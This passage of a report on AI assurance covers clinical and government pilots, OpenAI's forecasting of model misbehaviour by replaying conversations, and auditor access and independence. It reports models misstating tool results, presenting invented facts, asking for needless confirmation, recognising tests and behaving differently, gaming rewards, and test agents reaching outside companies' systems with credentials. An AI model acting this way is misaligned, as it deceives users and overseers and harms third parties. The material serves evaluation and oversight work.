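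Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the four basic descriptions through six other models. In the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the team rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, that share rose to 50%. But every one of those free answers recommended same-day care, which the graders placed in the "24–48 hours" category instead of "emergency department now". And 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. A single-message test can't show what happens after the patient replies, or settle whether same-day care is soon enough for a severe asthma attack, which is a question for doctors.

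Field tests can also find a benefit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guides people step by step through preparing for a medical appointment. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better matched to each patient's situation than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

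This is good evidence for the structured design, although it compares one chatbot with another and measures how people felt straight after the conversation. It doesn't show that the appointments went better. Mistakes also mattered less than in the Oxford study, because a doctor would see the patient afterwards and could correct them.

### Trials in Singapore and the United States

Most organisations that deploy AI have no research team to run studies like these. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a 2025 pilot in Singapore that paired 17 such organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. Almost all were already live, some only for selected users.

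Thirteen of the 17 participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks were little help with questions about an organisation's own documents, historical records were scarce, and testers could not use live production data during the pilot. So although the applications were deployed, the testers relied heavily on simulated or specially written cases. Most used only a few hundred cases, and many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, testers would need about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 suggested by a guest article in the report.

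The most useful lesson was to test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Changi General Hospital's tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up checks. The testers compared the final output with an expert's answer, then checked the extracted facts separately and used the medical guideline's decision tree to work out what those facts implied. If a recommendation is wrong, this shows whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. It also reveals critical omissions that a good average score can hide, such as a missing polyp count from a colonoscopy report.

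The organisers did not ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. Without those results, the pilot can't show how often the applications failed or whether testing improved them. Singapore has continued the pairings since July 2025 in a programme described in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It aims to encourage adoption, inform standards and support an assurance market, none of which requires publishing how the applications performed.

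The US standards agency NIST did publish scores from its ARIA pilot. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe how they tested seven applications from five organisations in three ways: with fixed prompts, with red teams, and with people using them for everyday tasks. NIST (2025) gives three examples, scored from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

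| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner looked safer on the fixed prompts than in the field, and the meal planner looked riskier. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the field scores average the judgments of trained annotators with the users' own ratings. But both differences remain when only the annotators' scores are compared. The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, and one of them asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few users would request.

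These tests still differed from real use, and NIST calls their conditions "pseudo-real world". The testers were told to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, but they did not have to carry out the plan. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind, which should make it easier for others to repeat them with more people.

### When a pilot is too risky or too small

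A pilot is too risky if a likely error could do serious harm before anyone notices it, or if the people affected can't refuse to take part, as with welfare applicants who need money for rent. In such cases it is better to extend the silent run. Amsterdam could have run its corrected model on new applications in spring 2023 while caseworkers carried on as before. Counting the flags would have shown that there were too many. To check for bias, the city could have had experts review a sample of flagged and unflagged applications, with no consequences for applicants. That would have taken staff time, but nobody would have faced an investigation because of the model.

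A pilot can also be safe but too small to show whether a model helps patients. At MetroHealth, 2.2% of hospital encounters involved sepsis, so a pilot with 500 patients would include about 11 cases. With so few cases, a model that caught seven could not be shown to be better than one that caught six. About 9% of MetroHealth's sepsis patients died in hospital, so the pilot would include about one death and could not show whether the alerts saved lives. The pilot could still show whether nurses read the alerts and how long each one took to deal with, which are good reasons to run it.

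Before a pilot starts, the assurer and the deployer should agree which questions it is large enough to answer, what they will compare its results with, and which results would stop it. If the decision depends on a question the pilot can't answer, the deployer needs a larger trial or a narrower use of the system. Extending a small pilot until the figures look good doesn't solve the problem, because repeated checks will eventually turn up a favourable week by chance.

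## Testing general-purpose models and agents under realistic conditions

General-purpose models are harder to test than a tool with a known purpose, such as a hospital's sepsis alert, because they have more uses than any test can cover and may behave differently when they detect a test. Agents are even harder to test because they change files, send messages and use accounts on systems that belong to other people. Testers can't easily copy those systems and shouldn't experiment on the real ones.

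Testers are poor at guessing what users will say, even on one narrow question. To test whether a chatbot would admit to being an AI, researchers used to rely almost entirely on questions that they or a program had written, such as "Are you a robot?". The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly. Participants were imagining a situation, so real conversations may differ again.

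One way round the guessing is to test a new model on conversations that people have already had.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how they did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for help with a budget, gets an answer and then asks for the total in euros. The team removes the old model's reply to the second request and has the unreleased model (the candidate) write a new one. They repeat this for a large random sample of conversations. Another AI model grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate in real use. After release, the team has the same model grade the candidate's real conversations and compares the observed rates with the forecasts.

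Eleven of the 20 kinds concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely telling a user that work is going on in the background.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results.

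The sample behind these forecasts left out a lot of traffic. The team used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic, and coding work in Codex. They also excluded conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. A company that builds a product on the API therefore gets little direct evidence from the forecasts, since its users and instructions were not in the sample.

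The method also covers only the next reply, so it could miss a model that gradually yields over ten messages of pressure. However, in the team's early experiments, longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, and used the results in its system cards. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on harmful content. Over three releases, they found 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

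Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were about extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the test showed no change while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. With all 27 cases included, even those where little changed, the lead was much smaller, at 20 to 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were more mixed. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

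| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
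| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across all the forecasts as a factor of 1.5. That sounds good, but a much cheaper forecast did about as well. The team also tried simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had, and scored both forecasts with

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

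where $p$ is the forecast rate, $N$ the number of real replies and $K$ the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score means that the real count was less surprising. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Frequent behaviours affect the average most, and the bad misses on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed the excellent forecast on tool results.

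The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most, but before release an assurer has only the forecast to indicate which behaviours will change. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. The real rate then moved in the forecast direction for five of them and in the opposite direction for three.

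It is safer to simulate the old model too and compare the two simulated rates, as Williams and colleagues did when they predicted the direction of change. Errors that affect both models equally then cancel out.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for something. The team forecast that this behavior would almost disappear, but it tripled, to about 21 times the forecast rate. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. The team suspects that the main cause was running the replays through different software from the live service, a mismatch it has since corrected. It estimates that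 without such mismatches the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, though only another release can confirm this.

An assurer who receives such a forecast can ask for the same check on the model now in use. If the simulation can't reproduce a rate the developer already knows, there's little reason to trust its forecast for a new model.

OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", meaning that the team put them on record in advance, but the paper's appendix shows that only the first of two sets was registered before release. The team registered that set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, the team found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. Once these were corrected, the simulation predicted rates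 better than the challenging prompts for six of the nine behaviours, down from eight. The March forecasts did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin. Williams and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these details, but the announcement omits them.

The grader is another weak point. The same GPT-5 graders marked the simulated and the real replies, so if they overlook a kind of deception in both, the forecast and the outcome would match closely but both be too low. To judge dishonest behaviour, the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to follow in later models.

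Replaying conversations can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, identified in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. By OpenAI's estimate, the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so finding the rarest and worst failures still requires tests designed to provoke them.

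Rates also drift while a model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

### Simulating the tools that an agent uses

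Evaluators can grade a chat reply on its own, but each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last one. A single coding task can involve hundreds of actions, such as reading a file, running a program or requesting a web page. Letting an unreleased agent take these actions on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution was to have another model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the response that the real system would have given. The team tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to GPT-5.4. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the simulating model

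- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real record 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

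This result is impressive, but it shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, and a stronger model might. Comparing how often the agent misbehaves in each setting is more useful. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the misbehavior rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't report how that forecast compared with GPT-5.5's behavior in real use.

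Coding agents are also easier to test in one respect, because testers can save a copy of the code and restore it later. An agent that books travel depends on prices, seat availability and other people's replies, which testers cannot restore to an earlier state.

### What outsiders can do without private conversations

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations and would have to use public ones, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Researchers built this public collection in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the chats.

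The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonest behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

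Some predictions were off by much more than the average. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to check a supplier's promise of "at most 1%" unless the result is far from that limit. Nobody has shown that WildChat works as well for other companies' models, and it may not, since the chats came from ChatGPT users.

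A deployer may be better placed than an outside auditor to test a model under realistic conditions. A retailer with a year of its own chatbot logs has the kind of traffic that OpenAI left out of its study. If its customers' privacy terms allow it, the retailer could replay 20,000 of those conversations through a new version before switching over. The sample would be small, but it would contain real questions from the retailer's customers about its products.

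### Recognising a test and behaving differently

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, drew attention to it after noticing that some versions of Claude recognised that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Apollo compared this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they know they are being watched. A later study by Apollo and the MATS research programme, covered in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real use.

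Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. For each traditional test, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

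These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. They don't show that it was thinking about being tested while it worked, let alone that it behaved differently as a result. For example, GPT-5.2 labelled 99.9% of the records from AIME, an American mathematics competition, as tests, but it never mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment. It has no obvious reason to solve a maths problem differently because it comes from an exam.

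Tests of honesty and obedience are more worrying, because a model could pass them by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested. GPT-5.2 voiced this suspicion in 26.8% of the runs designed to reveal scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But one test, about sabotaging safety work, accounted for more than half of the scheming runs and had a rate of 43.7%. In ten of the other 14 tests, the rate was below 1%. Assurers should therefore ask for the rate on each test, because a pooled rate may lead them to reject good tests along with bad ones.

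The team also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work. It appeared in 76% of runs in tests of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the job properly) and in 0.12% of real conversations. Another model read the reasoning and rated how much metagaming had affected GPT-5.2's decisions, giving an average of 72.7 out of 100 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings are some evidence of changed behaviour, but they rely on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A better experiment would keep the task the same, change only the clue that reveals it is a test, and see whether the model acts differently.

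The simulated conversations did well on all these measures, but the team had chosen an easy case. It replayed GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.2, so the earlier replies in each conversation were in the model's own style. In a forecast for a new model, those replies come from an older model. UK AISI found that models can sometimes notice that they didn't write text attributed to them. When researchers inserted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's preferences and asked about it, the model spotted the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases and raised no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning that anything was wrong. Ordinary replies from a closely related model would probably be harder to spot, but researchers could easily test this.

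### Models that adapt to who is asking

In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce ran an experiment that varied the user's identity while keeping the task the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the model a logged-in user's email address. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 user profiles in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They then gave Claude tasks unrelated to the user, such as grading an answer or estimating its own chance of solving a hard problem.

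With the well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence that it could solve hard problems was 1.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary Americans. Its confidence that it would do what it had just said it would do was 1.4 points lower, and its marks out of 10 for answers were 0.11 points lower. Invented colleagues at the same employers had a similar but weaker effect. These differences are too small to change most test results.

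The differences were much larger for some individuals. The researchers sent Claude requests that might or might not be harmful. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the rate at which Claude treated the requests as suspicious was 7.3 points lower than for ordinary users. For the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the AI industry, it was 14 points higher. On average, Claude refused well-known AI people no more or less often than ordinary users.

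The most extreme people out of 280 will look extreme partly by chance. The follow-up is stronger evidence because the team chose Askell before running new tests on 24 models from six families. Of these models, 22 were less confident with Askell than with two ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them, and none was significantly more confident with Askell. The effect still depends on the model. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky came first.

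The most important finding for assurers may be that the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned who the user was in fewer than 3% of their reasoning records, although users' identities still affected their behaviour. The figure was 64% for GLM-4.6, 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, an exception among the latest models. A system card's report that a model rarely mentions being tested is therefore weak evidence that the model is unaware of the test or unaffected by it.

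Testers often work from accounts that carry the name of a laboratory or a government institute. They can also run part of each test from an ordinary account and report any difference. Many alignment tests use made-up names and companies, so they won't show how a model treats real people it recognises.

### Sampling real use or looking for new problems

Some auditors conclude that they should watch real use instead. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can't trust test environments on their own and need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, was not convinced by evaluating random samples of real conversations, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

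Chiodo has the stronger argument about ordinary behaviour. The challenging prompts provided no useful information about extremist content, while real conversations showed its rate changing. But a serious failure appears in a sample of real use only after it has happened to somebody, which is too late when an agent has access to a bank account.

Deployment simulation answers part of Steinhardt's objection, because it shows how a new model handles old requests before anyone relies on it. It can't show what people will ask once the model can do something new. If a new version is the first that can make payments, earlier conversations won't include any payments to replay. An assurer then has to invent the situations, accept that the model may recognise some of them as tests, and start sampling real use as soon as the feature is live, with a low limit on the size of each payment.

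### When a realistic test reaches real systems

Testing agents under realistic conditions is risky because an agent can get out of a test environment that is connected to real services. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, involving three companies. Google said its model had used credentials that the model believed were within the scope of the test. If so, the model was wrong about where the test ended, which is an easier mistake to make when the test is more realistic.

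There may be more cases than these. Experts who advise the European Commission worry that many incidents go unreported, and Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report on an earlier incident in May, as the EU's AI Act required.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 2026). Its AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, Stanciuc cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies,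 and it has not found that either company broke the law.

The European Commission may not have the power to act when a model escapes from a test, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the law covers such escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the arguments Euronews gathered. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw such escapes. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the law in the testing phase, but argued that the law applies once a model gets out and affects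 the EU market.

The Commission has also told Soares that developers' duties to reduce serious risks apply throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its training. That is hard to reconcile with the official's promise to leave testing alone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Act is a product law built on ideas such as "placing on the market", which fit poorly when a model that nobody has sold causes damage.

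If Scannell is right, the AI Act doesn't require any regulator to check how safely developers run pre-release tests, so a buyer or assurer who wants this checked has to include it in the scope of the assurance work. Assurers who test agents themselves need to run those tests safely too. Before starting, they should list every system the agent can reach and who owns it, block all other connections, and use accounts and passwords that work nowhere else. Someone with the power to stop the run should watch it and know whom to call if the agent reaches a system that isn't on the list.

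## Judging the assurer: access, independence and competence

Two firms can run the same tests on the same agent and deserve very different amounts of trust. One may have seen only what the developer chose to show, may be hoping for the developer's business next year, or may have sent people who had never tested an agent. None of this appears in the test results, so anyone relying on a firm's signed conclusion also has to ask about its access, independence and competence.

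### How much the assurer could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor has to rely less on the company's word. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in the verdict, whether good or bad, so an AAL-3 audit might establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

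| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system through an API, in several versions and with filters on or off; an organisation chart, written statements and a few internal documents; typically for a few weeks | Most of what the company says, including that it has no undisclosed systems | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
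| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments; for months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and the company followed its release procedure this time |
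| AAL-3, high | Everything, including the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), for several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

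At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and safeguards that plainly fail. The auditor could miss abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out, and gaps between the company's written procedures and what its staff do. Brundage and colleagues admit that work at this level would not count as an audit in some other fields, but they include it because it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment.

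The main gain at AAL-2 is that the auditor repeats some of the company's tests instead of reading about them, which can expose a company that published only its best results. The auditor also checks for statistical patterns in the model's outputs to confirm that customers are getting the same model. Access to documents matters as much here as access to models. METR learned from correspondence that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in its staff survey, which testing through an API could not have revealed.

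AAL-3 adds compute accounting, a record of how the company uses its computing power. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips, so a company that can account for all its chips has little room for a secret training run. At AAL-4, assurers assume the company will cheat if it can. Their methods include dismantling sample chips to look for tampering and paying bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

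They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

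Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in developers granting more access. Because the levels are only a proposal, an assurer that writes "AAL-2" on a report has rated its own work. The label is worth checking against the list of what the assurer saw.

Deep access to one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine a safe flagship product and never hear about an internal model with broader permissions and fewer filters. Or the public API might have excellent security while the company stores its model weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor praised. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, even when an audit concentrates on one product.

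When a company withholds information without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst, as standards for financial audits allow. This is stricter than just noting that the information is missing, and it gives the company a reason to cooperate. Because a company may have a legal duty to keep certain data private, the approach would be unfair without some way to settle disputes, so they also call for independent arbitration.

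### Evaluators inside the company

METR's work in 2026 gives a good idea of the access developers will currently agree to. From mid-February to mid-March, it assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information such as how it uses these models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

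METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose in its public report, but they had no editorial control over the report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. These terms go well beyond AAL-1, though the assessment covered only a month.

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making this kind of access permanent. Under the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan immediately. He admitted that although the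 company publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) cites this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* to support the argument that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". He expects that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will make friends there and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

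Amodei's comparison with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees, is weaker than it looks because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges objects that bank supervisors have state power behind them, while METR has only the access Anthropic allows.

But keeping auditors at a distance has drawbacks too. Chiodo himself thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are no more use to them than none. An auditor who talks to engineers every day for months will learn things that no document contains, but will also get to know the engineers, which could weaken the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and its auditor, which addresses the influence of job offers but not of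 friendships. A sensible compromise might be to rotate the auditors who work inside the company and have colleagues who have never worked there write the conclusion.

Amodei's plan lets Anthropic redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards is still wary, because she expects the company to choose what to redact for political and commercial reasons.

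Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. The arrangement began in October. The team's six members had company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but the assessment opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended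 on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This partly supports Edwards's prediction. Anthropic's reason is commercial, although a company worried about the pace of AI could also give it in good faith. Readers learned what METR concluded but could not retrace most of the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Deeper access gave the evaluators more evidence than they had in the spring, but they could share less of the most important evidence.

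METR still disagreed with its host despite redaction. On the same day, it published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, which had first appeared without an independent check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Amodei's promise about unfavourable findings therefore held this time, but METR's main conclusion favoured the company, and a harsher one would have tested the promise better.

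Readers can accept redactions if the contract lists the permitted reasons in advance and lets the assurer state publicly what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. Someone other than the company's managers should also see the full text, and Brundage and colleagues suggest the board and, in some cases, a regulator.

### Who pays and who chooses

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract, and a company that expects bad news can look for a more lenient auditor. This can affect the results even if neither side is dishonest, because lenient firms will get more work.

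METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations. It relies on donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflict it can't remove. However, it accepts free model access and tokens (credit for running the models) from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gyges argues that METR is not independent because AI companies give it free tokens, which they normally sell and which are worth a great deal of money. Free use of a model to test it seems harmless to me, since a food inspector doesn't pay for samples either.

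But METR also uses tokens for its own research and engineering, and it could lose that benefit if it fell out with a supplier.

Gyges also traces METR's donations, which recently included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded that programme. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with similar ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

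None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its two published disagreements with Anthropic suggest it hasn't. Auditors in other fields still have to avoid such ties, because outsiders can't see whether a friendship or a donor has influenced a judgment. METR has about 35 employees, so it would have trouble replacing everyone with ties to a company.

In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on a leading model could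 hurt its own sales. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company would help more than any disclosure. Anthropic has proposed federal rules under which large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping". Paying an evaluator is itself a financial tie, so the rules would have to exempt the fee or route it through a third party. Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the company pay for AAL-3 audits. A regulator could, for example, charge every developer a levy and pay the auditors out of it.

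A buyer can learn a lot about an assurer's independence by asking to see its contract with the developer. The contract should show who pays, who set the scope, who can end the work early, and what happens if the developer dislikes a draft. If neither party will share even a summary, the buyer should treat the report as a better-informed version of the developer's claims.

### Whether the assurer is up to the job

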